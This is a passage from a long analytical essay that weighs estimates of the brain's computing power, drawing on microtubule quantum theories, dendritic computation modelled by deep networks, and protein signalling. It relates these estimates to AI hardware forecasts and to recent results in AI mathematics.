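Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark had tested a different model, but their lifetimes are too optimistic because they used the dipole of a single tubulin. They estimate that about a billion tubulins have to share one superposition for gravity to collapse it within half a second, and a billion tubulins have far more ions nearby than one does. If those ions act independently, Tegmark's method implies that the lifetime is divided by the square root of the number of tubulins. A lifetime of 10^-4 seconds then becomes about 3 × 10^-9 seconds, and a lifetime of 10^-1 seconds becomes about 3 × 10^-6 seconds.

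The gel raises another difficulty because it has to isolate the microtubules during the quantum computation and then liquefy so that they can exchange signals with the rest of the cell. At 40 conscious moments per second, it would have to complete this cycle every 25 milliseconds. Hagan and colleagues also suggest that energy from GTP might sustain the quantum state, much as a power supply sustains a laser. But the dimers in a stable microtubule have mostly split their GTP already, which would leave little of this energy.

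Their most serious objection to Tegmark is that his formula makes superpositions shorter-lived as the temperature falls, which is the opposite of what happens in laboratories. However, their corrected formula has the same fault, so the objection casts doubt on their figures as well as his.

In 2009 Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues added to these doubts by calculating that microtubules could support only a weak form of coherence, well short of the highly ordered states that versions of Orch OR then relied on. Hameroff and Penrose have since changed the theory to favour magnetic dipoles, which come from the spin of electrons or perhaps of atomic nuclei. Nuclear spins can stay isolated for long periods, and the calculations in the table don't directly apply to spins. Hameroff and Penrose also point out that plants seem to use quantum effects to move energy through proteins during photosynthesis,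 at ordinary temperatures. This shows that warmth and water don't rule out every quantum effect, but those effects last about a picosecond at most, and 25 milliseconds is more than ten billion times longer.

### What recent experiments found

Some theories of gravitational collapse predict that it jolts charged particles and makes them emit faint radiation. Physicists in Italy searched for this radiation with a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. In 2022 they reported finding none of the radiation that Diósi's version predicts. Penrose's original version doesn't predict any radiation, so the result doesn't rule it out. Hameroff and Penrose describe a more direct test, in which experimenters would put a crystal 10 micrometres across in a superposition of two positions separated by about the width of an atomic nucleus. The superposition should collapse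 after some seconds or minutes. Collapse in the predicted time would be a major discovery in physics, but it would provide no evidence about microtubules.

Other experiments have tested how tubulin, which contains the amino acid tryptophan, handles light. Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Theorists predicted that large, regular networks of tryptophan would show superradiance, in which many molecules share the absorbed energy and release it faster than one molecule would alone. In 2024, Majed Chergui led experiments that shone ultraviolet light on such networks, including microtubules, and measured the light they emitted. The results fitted the prediction.

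So a collective quantum effect can occur in microtubules without extreme cold. But superradiance shortens the excited state, and Orch OR needs a state that lasts milliseconds. The experimenters also had to supply the ultraviolet light, and studies of the faint light the human body gives off have found no ultraviolet.

At Princeton, Aarat Kalra and Gregory Scholes excited molecules in tubulin with light and found that the energy spread about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, farther than they expected. Anaesthetics reduced the distance, which is interesting because they also remove consciousness. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin dimer, and energy can hop between neighbouring molecules without long-lived superposition.

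In a third experiment, from 2024, a group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that binds to and stabilises microtubules. The researchers then had them breathe an anaesthetic gas and timed how long the rats took to lose the reflex that turns them the right way up. Rats given the drug took over a minute longer than untreated ones. Hameroff and Penrose had already cited an experiment with tadpoles, in which a fluorescent anaesthetic bound to microtubules in the brain.

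These results suggest that microtubules play some part in how anaesthetics work. They don't show that this part is quantum, because a drug that stabilises microtubules could also change how neurons transport materials or release transmitter. Anaesthetics also bind to many proteins besides tubulin, and one study found that halothane bound to tubulin and about three dozen others. To support Orch OR, researchers would have to detect a superposition in the microtubules of a living neuron and show that an anaesthetic ends it at doses that cause unconsciousness.

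### What AI results in mathematics bear on

Penrose's argument has practical implications that are easier to test than his proposal about microtubules. He expected that sensitive enough questioning would, in most cases, eventually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. He also didn't believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as the robot mathematician in his dialogue in *Shadows of the Mind*. If understanding is non-computable, we would expect machines to struggle most visibly in mathematics, the field he took his argument from.

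Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on a corrected version of the tier. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problem setters already knew the answers, so the scores measure skill at hard mathematics but not the ability to discover new results.

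The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI (2026) released on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, may be evidence of that ability. An unreleased model wrote them, and many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No independent verification was known a day later, which is unsurprising for so many papers. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims.

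The FrontierMath results alone make the practical forecast much less plausible. Penrose could say that these systems rely on human understanding because they learned from proofs people wrote, much as he said the author of Maudlin's table would have to supply the understanding. That may be true, but it matters little to a forecast if the systems can also solve problems they have never seen.

Computers' success at proving hard theorems doesn't refute Penrose's logical argument, which is about what a formal system can't prove, such as its own consistency. Lean works within a formal system, and everything it verifies is provable in that system. No number of proved theorems can show that a program captures everything mathematicians could establish in principle. The argument depends on whether mathematicians can be certain of their own consistency, and test scores provide no evidence about that.

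Penrose allows that individual mathematicians, and perhaps the whole mathematical community, fall well short of the ideal understanding he describes. A machine could therefore outperform every living mathematician without reaching that ideal. Such a machine would be enough for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which requires a machine better than people at designing machines but doesn't require one that can solve the halting problem.

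None of this settles whether such a machine would be conscious. Chalmers distinguishes simulating the brain's behaviour from producing consciousness, and both from explaining it. Mathematical results bear only on behaviour. He also doubts that Penrose's physics would explain consciousness any better than computation does, since it is just as unclear why a quantum process in a microtubule should feel like anything.

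## Dendrites and the single neuron as a deep network

The evidence that dendrites compute is much stronger than the evidence that microtubules do. Experimenters have recorded electrical events in dendrites for decades, and neuroscientists agree that these events can affect when a neuron fires. They disagree about how much computing power a machine would need to reproduce these effects. Estimates based on dendrites reach about 10^21 FLOP/s, but most of that figure comes from the choice of program used to imitate the neuron.

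### How a dendrite combines its inputs

A neuron-level model adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive. In a real dendrite the location matters, even if the membrane does nothing except let current leak through. The current through an open channel depends on the gap between the dendrite's voltage and a fixed voltage for that type of channel. At most excitatory synapses, which push a neuron towards firing, the fixed voltage is about 0 millivolts. Suppose a branch rests at −70 millivolts and one input raises it to −50. The gap shrinks from 70 millivolts to 50, so a second input on that branch lets in nearly 30% less current than it would have alone. The same input on a distant branch would have had almost its full effect.

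This passive interaction already lets a neuron do something a neuron-level model can't. For example, a neuron might receive inputs A and B on one branch and C and D on another. If inputs on the same branch weaken each other enough, the neuron can fire for A with C and for B with D, but not for A with B or C with D. A simple weighted sum with a threshold can't produce this result, because firing for the first two pairs requires the four weights to add up to at least twice the threshold, and not firing for the other two requires them to add up to less.

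NMDA receptors make nearby inputs strengthen each other. These receptors are channels that open when the transmitter glutamate binds to them, but at resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks the channel. If neighbouring synapses have already raised the voltage, the ion leaves and current flows in, which raises the voltage further. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the inputs don't have to arrive at the same moment. A cluster of active synapses can therefore produce a much larger response than the sum of their separate effects.

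A neuron's response can also depend on the order of its inputs. In 2010 Tiago Branco, Beverley Clark and Michael Häusser activated a row of synapses along one branch in different sequences. The voltage at the cell body rose higher when the sequence ran from the tip of the branch inwards than when it ran outwards.

When the voltage in a branch rises far enough, the branch can produce its own pulse, called a dendritic spike. This spike may reach the cell body and help trigger an ordinary spike, or die out on the way. Ordinary spikes also travel from the cell body into the dendrites, so signals flow in both directions.

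### Dendritic spikes in rats and in human tissue

Most early recordings of dendritic spikes came from slices of brain tissue, so it was unclear how often the spikes happen in a living animal. In 2013 Spencer Smith and colleagues recorded from dendrites in the visual cortex of living mice and found that dendritic spikes made the neurons more selective for the orientation of what the animal saw.

In 2017, Jason Moore and colleagues implanted fine electrodes in the cortex of rats that were free to move around. Some of the electrodes picked up signals that seemed to come from a single dendrite, in some cases for days. The dendrites spiked several times as often as cell bodies do, and up to about ten times as often while the rats explored. The voltage between spikes also varied widely, which suggests that dendrites use graded signals as well as all-or-nothing spikes.

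The university's announcement of this work suggested that the brain might have more than 100 times the computing capacity people had assumed, because dendrites take up nearly 100 times the volume of cell bodies. Volume is a poor guide to computing capacity, since a long stretch of dendrite may only carry a signal. Even if the factor of 100 is right, it would raise an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^17, the top of the usual neuron-level range. Under the hardware argument, the forecast date would then be about ten years later if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.

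Albert Gidon and colleagues studied human neurons in 2020, using cortical tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. In the dendrites of cells in layers 2 and 3, they found a type of calcium spike that nobody had described before. It was largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger it and shrank as the input grew stronger.

A dendrite like this could compute the function XOR ("exclusive or"), which responds to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A single unit that sums its inputs can't do that, because if each input alone reaches the threshold, the two together must exceed it. Textbooks therefore use XOR to show why artificial networks need more than one layer. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated the computation in a model of the cell but didn't observe a neuron in a person performing it. A computer needs only a few operations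 per branch to imitate it, so a neuron can be more capable than a neuron-level model without requiring much computation to simulate.

### A seven-layer network that imitates one cell

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to imitate a whole neuron in order to measure how complicated it is. They used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, one of the largest types of cortical neuron. The simulation divides the cell into 639 compartments and calculates the current through up to 12 types of ion channel in each. Each compartment has one excitatory and one inhibitory input, or 1,278 in total. Together, these inputs delivered about as many spikes as 8,000 excitatory synapses active once per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses active four times per second. The simulated cell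 fired about once per second.

The artificial network received the same input spikes and had to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would fire and what its voltage would be. An artificial network consists of layers of simple units that each sum their weighted inputs and apply a non-linear function to the result. The successful design was a temporal convolutional network, which processes a window of recent input at every time step. It had seven layers with 128 channels each. The version published in *Neuron* in 2021 gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers.

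The network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage below the firing threshold. For spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to a randomly chosen one in which it didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

A network with an AUC of 0.99 can still produce many false alarms, because a cell that fires once per second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. At the threshold the researchers chose for turning scores into spikes, the network produced about two false alarms per second, twice the number of real spikes. This count makes the network look worse than it is, because a prediction that is one millisecond early or late counts as an error.

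They then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. An artificial network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 128 units predicted the spikes with an AUC of 0.9913, as well as seven layers had before. Most of the cell's apparent depth therefore comes from NMDA receptors rather than its shape or its other channels. The receptors also gave the farthest dendrites more influence. Without them, the artificial network gave almost no weight to inputs at the top of the dendritic tree.

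The researchers needed only four hidden units in one layer to imitate a single branch with NMDA receptors, using the branch and nine synapses from Branco's study. The network was trained on random inputs, but the peak voltages it predicted for different sequences had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual ones, compared with 0.86 for a formula that Branco's group had proposed.

### From one cell to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

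Carlsmith turned this result into an estimate for the whole brain. The seven-layer network has about ten million weights and uses each of them roughly once per time step, so it performs about 10^7 multiply-adds per millisecond. Each multiply-add is two FLOPs, which gives:

10^7 multiply-adds × 2 FLOPs × 1,000 milliseconds = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron

2 × 10^10 × 10^11 neurons = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

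This figure is far above the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith finds plausible. It is the computation one particular program would need to imitate one particular simulation. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because a much smaller network might do as well and their training method may have missed it. They also searched only two families of networks.

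In their own test case, this method overestimates the computation needed by a factor of more than 10,000. Before they turned to the layer 5 cell, they trained a network to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard neuron-level model whose voltage decays steadily, jumps when a spike arrives and resets when the neuron fires. The model neuron had 100 synapses, and the network needed the last 80 milliseconds of input, so its one hidden unit had 8,000 weights. By Carlsmith's arithmetic, that is 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s. But the model neuron receives only about 330 spikes per second. A direct simulation needs one addition per spike and one multiplication per millisecond for the decay, or about 1,300 FLOP/s.

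Most of this waste comes from processing the same input repeatedly. The integrate-and-fire neuron keeps a running total, while the convolutional network reprocesses the whole window every millisecond and multiplies mostly by zero. The network that models the layer 5 cell has the same problem. Connecting 43 milliseconds of 1,278 inputs to 128 units takes about seven million weights, even with only one hidden layer. So the finding that the cell needs seven layers adds little to the estimate of 2 × 10^21, which would be nearly as high for a shallow network that read its input in the same way.

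That shallow network also predicted the spikes of the full cell, including its NMDA receptors, with an AUC of 0.977. Whether the difference between 0.977 and 0.991 matters depends on whether the brain relies on the exact millisecond in which a neuron fires, and we can't learn that by imitating a single cell.

The energy figures also suggest that the brain performs fewer than 2 × 10^21 operations per second. It can split at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so each molecule would have to power about ten operations. A machine might still need that many FLOPs if its program imitated the brain inefficiently.

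### How much a branching tree adds

Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel had reached a much simpler description in 2003. They simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found that a two-layer network predicted its firing rate well. In the first layer, each of the cell's few dozen thin end branches sums its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function. In the second, the cell body sums the results and applies a threshold.

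The two-layer model predicts the average firing rate, not the time of each spike. Beniaguev and colleagues object that earlier studies of this kind lacked a realistic number of synapses, the full range of dendritic mechanisms or precise timing, all of which their own study added. But if the brain mostly uses firing rates, two layers may be enough.

The shape of the dendrites gives another reason to expect a modest cost. Branches join on their way to the cell body, and each junction turns two branches into one, so a tree with 1,000 tips has at most 999 junctions. If non-linear steps happen in the branches or where they join, the number of inputs limits the number of steps. Carlsmith gives an example. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs and a non-linear step takes 10 FLOPs. A neuron-level model needs 1,000 FLOPs to sum the inputs and 10 for the step at the cell body, or 1,010. Now divide the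 inputs among ten branches, each with a non-linear step of its own:

1,000 for the inputs + 10 × 10 for the branches + 10 to add the branches + 10 at the cell body = 1,120 FLOPs

Ten non-linear branches make the neuron only 11% more expensive.

This argument wrongly assumes that all 1,000 inputs arrive together. Real synapses receive perhaps one spike per second, and a program can skip a synapse while nothing arrives there. It may not be able to skip the branches, because their voltages keep changing between spikes. If it has to recalculate them every millisecond, the neuron-level model needs 1,000 FLOPs per second for the inputs and 10,000 for the cell body, or 11,000 in total. The version with branches needs 1,000 plus 120,000, or 121,000, which is eleven times as many.

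Still, at 121,000 FLOP/s each, 10^11 neurons would need about 10^16 FLOP/s, compared with the 10^21 estimated from the seven-layer network. Simulating real dendrites could take more computation than the example suggests, since they have more than ten branches and signals also travel outwards from the cell body, but it would have to take about 100,000 times more to match the estimate from the network.

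### Smaller networks for the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues published their data and invited others to look for smaller networks. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found one by giving the artificial neuron a set of memory units, each of which holds a number that fades at its own rate. At every time step, a small network with one hidden layer updates the units of this ELM neuron by combining new inputs with what remains in memory, so the program doesn't have to reread old input.

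With about 53,000 parameters, the ELM neuron passed an AUC of 0.991, the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had treated as good enough. A second version, which first adds up the inputs on each branch much as Poirazi's model does, needed 8,104 parameters. The smallest version above the threshold had 5,329. An LSTM, a standard type of network with memory, needed 266,000.

We can apply Carlsmith's calculation to these networks. In the table, we assume that each parameter is used in about one multiply-add per millisecond, so the FLOP/s figures are approximate.

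| Network | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 10^7 | 10^18 |

A better choice of program lowered the estimate by a factor of nearly 2,000 without any new discovery about neurons. The lower estimate also makes the date predicted by the hardware argument earlier. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10^18 calculations per second in about 2041, but 2 × 10^21 only in about 2055.

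The smallest version also supports the tree argument. It has 45 branches with 65 inputs each (some inputs feed more than one branch), so 2,925 of its parameters, more than half, are input weights. The other 2,400 or so implement all the non-linear interaction between branches, including the memory.

However, a neuron-level model would still miss some of this cell's complexity. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions took between 10 and 20 memory units, many more than traditional simple models have, and that removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse. The branch version also depends on information about which synapses are neighbours, and its predictions get worse if the inputs are assigned to the wrong branches.

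All of these networks imitate a simulated cell under random input, so they lack whatever the simulation leaves out. The simulation has fixed synapses, while a living neuron changes its synapses as it learns. The last column also multiplies by 10^11 as if every neuron were a large layer 5 pyramidal cell. According to the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, about 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. A granule cell has only about four dendrites and 15 inputs, so the total is too high even if the computation estimated for each layer 5 cell is right.

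### Whether complex neurons do useful work

To learn what a neuron's complexity is good for, which imitating it doesn't show, researchers can build networks of complex units and test whether they perform better than networks of simple ones. Even a single ELM neuron, with 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters, correctly classified whether a path connected two dots in a picture 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It received the picture one pixel at a time. This neuron was much larger than the one that imitated the layer 5 cell, and Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from it about what real neurons can learn.

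Three of the same researchers later studied networks of such neurons in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026). They gave each network a fixed number of parameters and varied whether it had many simple neurons or a few complex ones. The tasks were to add two spoken digits and to predict the next character in Wikipedia text.

Networks performed best with neurons of intermediate complexity and worst with very simple or very complex ones. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters in the text task, the best design grew from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 more complex neurons with 25 each. They explain the intermediate optimum with a simple model in which a neuron that is too simple sends a noisy signal, while a network with too many neurons sends largely redundant information. An intermediate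 optimum also appeared when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead of parameters.

Dendrites may well be worth the resources they take in a brain, and artificial networks might gain from units that resemble them. But in these experiments, complexity inside the neuron and the number of neurons partly substitute for each other. A machine could make up for simpler units by having more of them, which would take extra resources but wouldn't require reproducing each dendrite.

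### Dettmers's estimate and his forecast

Dettmers used dendrites to argue against the singularity in a 2015 blog post, before any of these networks existed. He thought Kurzweil's forecast relied on outdated neuroscience, because it treated neurons mainly as devices that fire and ignored most of what happens inside them. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^19 did allow for dendrites, but he based his dates on 10^16. Dettmers proposed that a neuron works like a whole convolutional network, then the leading type of program for image recognition.

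A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the input, multiplying and adding at every position. Convolutional networks often follow this with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each neighbourhood. Dettmers compared max-pooling to a dendritic spike, which strongly amplifies the signals in the branches around it.

He based the size of the filters on anatomy. A granule cell has about four dendrites with three branches each. He chose five time steps because people take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. A granule cell's filter is therefore 3 × 4 × 5, or 60 numbers. Purkinje cells, the giant neurons that receive the granule cells' signals, have about 1,000 dendrites and 100,000 inputs, and he gave them filters of 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000 numbers.

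The Purkinje cells dominate the result. If a convolution costs the size of the input times the size of the filter, one pass takes:

- granule cell: (15 × 5) × 60 = 4,500 multiplications
- Purkinje cell: (100,000 × 5) × 50,000 = 2.5 × 10^10 multiplications

There are only about 100 million Purkinje cells, but together they need 2.5 × 10^18 multiplications per pass, about 10,000 times as many as all the granule cells. About 400 passes per second would bring the total to Dettmers's estimate of 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He considered this a lower bound because it leaves out the chemistry inside the cell.

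His estimate isn't a lower bound on the computing power a machine needs. Sliding a filter across all the inputs multiplies every input by every number in the filter, as if each synapse interacted separately with every branch. In a real dendritic tree, a synapse acts first on its own branch. If we sum 100,000 inputs and spend 10 FLOPs on each of 10,000 branches every millisecond, a Purkinje cell needs 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and 100 million of them need 2 × 10^16. He also repeats the calculation more often than necessary. Steps of a thirtieth of a second need only 30 passes per second, which alone would lower his estimate to less than 10^20 FLOP/s.

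Dettmers knew of a method that needs less computation than convolution. He wrote that brain simulations use simple approximations to the equations for electrical activity and reproduce the activity of real neurons fairly well. He chose convolution because a network can learn its filters from examples, and he thought the simpler method couldn't form meaningful memories. The ELM neuron, a compact model of a neuron, has since learned from examples too.

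His emphasis on the cerebellum is another problem. He wrote that it carries out almost all of the brain's computation, although the cortex performs almost all the important functions. People born without a cerebellum have trouble with movement and speech, but some live fairly ordinary lives. An estimate that assigns nearly all operations to a region people can partly do without is a poor guide to how much computation human intelligence requires.

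To get a date, Dettmers started from Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer. He credited it with only 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, its result on a test that depends heavily on moving data, because he thought the usual ranking exaggerates what such machines can do in practice. From there to 10^21 is 21 doublings. He gave three dates:

| Assumption about growth | Date |
|---|---|
| "Moore's Law" | 2037 |
| 1.8 years per doubling, the average of the previous 60 years | 2053 |
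| 3 years per doubling, the rate for network connections | 2078 |

The first date implies a doubling about once a year, faster than the 18 months to two years that people usually mean by Moore's law. Dettmers preferred the last date, and because he considered his brain estimate too low, he thought even a date after 2100 might be close to correct. He concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely. If the brain estimate is instead 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly what the smallest ELM neuron implies, the same starting point and three years per doubling lead to about 2047.

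Dettmers also rejected the idea that better algorithms could make do with less computing power than the brain has. He argued that evolution has ruthlessly optimised an organ that needs so many resources, and that it would be arrogant to expect to do better when we don't understand how the brain learns. Evolution probably has made the brain efficient in its use of calories and of materials a cell can build, but that doesn't minimise the number of FLOPs a computer needs to get the same results. When a reader suggested estimating the brain's computing power from its energy use, Dettmers replied that this would give a very good estimate. Christiano's version of that calculation gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about a fiftieth of Dettmers's estimate.

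In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, Dettmers no longer relies on the brain estimate and argues instead from the limits of hardware. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do everything people can, which he insists includes physical work.) Moving data across a chip takes more and more resources relative to calculating with it, so faster arithmetic alone helps little. He thinks graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as arithmetic with shorter numbers, down to four bits. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

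Dettmers also argues more generally that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. A self-improving machine would face the same diminishing returns, so he expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do without setting off an intelligence explosion. This is the old reply to Good, and it would apply however much computation dendrites perform. But Dettmers doesn't give the numbers needed to support it, and returns can diminish while still leaving room for machines far more capable than people.

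If he is right about hardware, the brain estimate matters more than it did in his first forecast. Kurzweil could treat a higher estimate as a delay, because he expected the doublings to continue. If they stop, affordable computers might never reach 10^21 FLOP/s. A forecast based on 10^15 FLOP/s would hardly change, since ten V100 processors already provided that much in 2020 for about $100,000.

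## Proteins, synapses and glia as computing elements

Dettmers's estimate and those based on counting spikes leave out the chemistry inside the cell. According to Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, the neurobiologist Steven Rose suspects that the brain also processes information through genes and hormones, in which case its processing power may be many orders of magnitude higher than spike counts suggest. Researchers' estimates of how much computing this chemistry does differ by a factor of a million, although the researchers mostly accept the same biology.

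### How a protein computes

Many proteins can switch between two shapes, one active and one inactive. Enzymes called kinases trigger the change by attaching a phosphate group taken from ATP, and enzymes called phosphatases reverse it by removing the phosphate. In *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*, Bray (1995) considers a protein with two phosphate sites, each with its own kinase. If the protein is active only when both sites carry a phosphate, it acts somewhat like an AND gate. If one phosphate is enough, it acts like an OR gate.

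Suppose a cell contains 1,000 copies of the AND protein, and that calcium activates one kinase and a hormone activates the other. When both signals are strong, each kinase might keep a phosphate on 90% of its sites. If the two sites fill independently, 81% of the copies carry both phosphates, so 810 are active. If the hormone disappears and its kinase fills only 10% of its sites, the number of active copies falls to 90. The output is graded, and the cell in effect multiplies two fractions. Real responses can be sharper, for example when a protein has several parts that change shape together.

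The cell used 1,000 molecules to do one multiplication. The next step in the chain responds to how many copies are active, so it hardly matters which ones.

The protein may itself be a kinase that switches other proteins, so a cell can build circuits. Bray cites theoretical work showing that linked chemical reactions could in principle carry out any computation. *Programming Molecular Systems To Emulate a Learning Spiking Neuron* describes a designed set of reactions that fires and learns like a neuron, where the weight of each input is the amount of a particular molecule.

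Microtubule models show that a structure could compute if it followed the right rules. The evidence for computation by protein circuits is much better, because biologists have found these circuits at work in living cells. In bacteria such as *E. coli*, receptors on the surface detect food and harmful chemicals and change how many copies of a protein called CheY carry a phosphate. CheY diffuses to the motor that turns the bacterium's tail and changes the motor's direction of rotation, all in less than a tenth of a second. Slower enzymes add up to four small chemical groups to each receptor or remove them, which cancels the effect of a steady signal within several seconds. This lets a single cell respond to whether conditions are getting better or worse.

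Neurons have protein switches too. One is CaMKII, an enzyme that calcium switches on at active synapses. It attaches phosphates to other proteins and to itself, and once it carries enough of them, it stays active after the calcium has gone. Its activity depends on both the frequency and size of the calcium pulses.

Many proteins build structures, produce movement or break down waste, and Bray calls it inappropriate to describe these as computing devices. He also stresses that most signals between proteins depend on diffusion. A small molecule can reach any part of a typical mammalian cell in a tenth of a second, but proteins take longer. Some steps are much faster. An ion channel, for example, can change state in less than 50 microseconds.

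### Thagard's estimate and Bhalla's

Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, used protein computing to argue that Kurzweil and Moravec had greatly underestimated the brain. Thagard, a philosopher, started from a typical cell, which contains about a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds. He treated every protein in the brain's neurons as a small processor and supposed that each neuron could influence a million others through hormones:

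10^9 proteins × 10^11 neurons = 10^17 processors

10^17 processors × 10^6 connections = 10^23 calculations per second

The first product should be 10^20, which raises the total to 10^26, the same as one of Hameroff's estimates from microtubules. Carlsmith lists Thagard's figure as 10^21, which matches neither the original total nor the corrected one.

Thagard's choice of numbers to multiply is a bigger problem than the arithmetic slip. He admits that he doesn't know how to estimate how many neurons one neuron can reach with hormones, so the million is a guess. A neuron also releases hormones as a whole cell. Its billion proteins don't each send a separate message to a million neurons, so there is no reason to multiply the two numbers. The calculation also counts connections without including a rate, so the result is in calculations per second only if each connection performs one calculation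 per second.

The computational neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla also believes that neurons do far more computing than the usual picture of electrical signals suggests. But according to Carlsmith, Bhalla's 2014 estimate is only about 10^6 chemical computations per second in each neuron, or 10^17 per second for a brain of 10^11 neurons. That is a millionth of Thagard's published figure and at the top of the usual neuron-level range.

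We get about the same number as Bhalla if we count the amount of each kind of protein instead of individual molecules. A billion proteins of 10,000 kinds means 100,000 copies of each kind on average. If the cell responds only to how many copies of each kind are active, those copies represent one number, and the neuron has about 10,000 such numbers. Updating each of them 100 times per second takes 10^6 updates per second. The table compares this with other ways of counting.

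| What is counted | Per neuron per second | Whole brain per second |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of 10,000 kinds of protein, updated 100 times per second | 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Bhalla's chemical computations | 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Levels of 100 proteins at each of 10,000 synapses, updated ten times per second | 10^7 | 10^18 |
| Every protein molecule, changing once per second | 10^9 | 10^20 |
| Thagard's connections, as published | 10^12 | 10^23 |
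| Thagard's connections, with the product corrected | 10^15 | 10^26 |

The lower rows of the table treat molecules as separate processors even when they do the same job. The upper rows could be too low, because each update might take ten FLOPs or more and a protein can have more than two states. Bray mentions an enzyme with at least ten phosphate sites, which allow at least 1,024 patterns. Nobody knows how many of these patterns affect the cell.

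The brain's limited energy supply makes the highest counts of protein changes implausible. Adding a phosphate to a protein uses one ATP molecule, and the brain can split at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. If its neurons contain 10^20 proteins, each protein could gain a phosphate only twice per second on average, even if the brain used energy for nothing else. Adding 10^23 phosphates per second would take about 500 times the brain's ATP supply.

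Thagard noted that Kurzweil expected computers to pass 10^23 calculations per second by 2060, so even the high figure only delayed the forecast. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every sixteen months, it will reach Bhalla's 10^17 calculations per second in about 2036 and Thagard's 10^23 in about 2063.

Thagard also doubted the forecasts for a reason that doesn't depend on his estimate. He thought programs would struggle to direct their own problem solving because they lack emotions, which people rely on to judge what matters. He cited patients with damage to the links between the brain's emotional and reasoning areas, who kept their verbal and mathematical abilities but made very poor decisions. Emotions depend on many transmitters and hormones, in loops that also involve the immune system, and he suspected this would be too complicated to program. He expected computers to excel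 in specialized areas, as IBM's chess machine had, but not to have every human mental ability or anything like human consciousness.

The patients are good evidence that people need emotions to make decisions. They don't show that a machine needs the same chemistry, because it might evaluate its options differently. Thagard himself allows that software might one day do for computers what emotions do for us.

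### What a synapse stores

In a neuron-level model, a synapse is a single number, its weight. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated how precisely a real synapse can store its weight. In electron microscope images of a tiny block of rat hippocampus, they looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. The two synapses in such a pair have received the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the neuron sets it. Paired synapses were nearly identical in size, while sizes across the whole block varied about sixtyfold. At that precision, the range contains about 26 distinguishable sizes, so each synapse could store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

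This estimate depends on the standard for counting two synapse sizes as distinguishable. Bartol and colleagues used a standard under which an ideal observer would judge correctly 69% of the time whether a signal was above or below a threshold. A stricter standard would give fewer distinguishable sizes, and therefore fewer bits. They also measured synapse size, which is a good but imperfect guide to strength. Carlsmith cites other estimates between 0.25 and 5 bits, and some researchers think a synapse may have as few as two distinguishable strengths.

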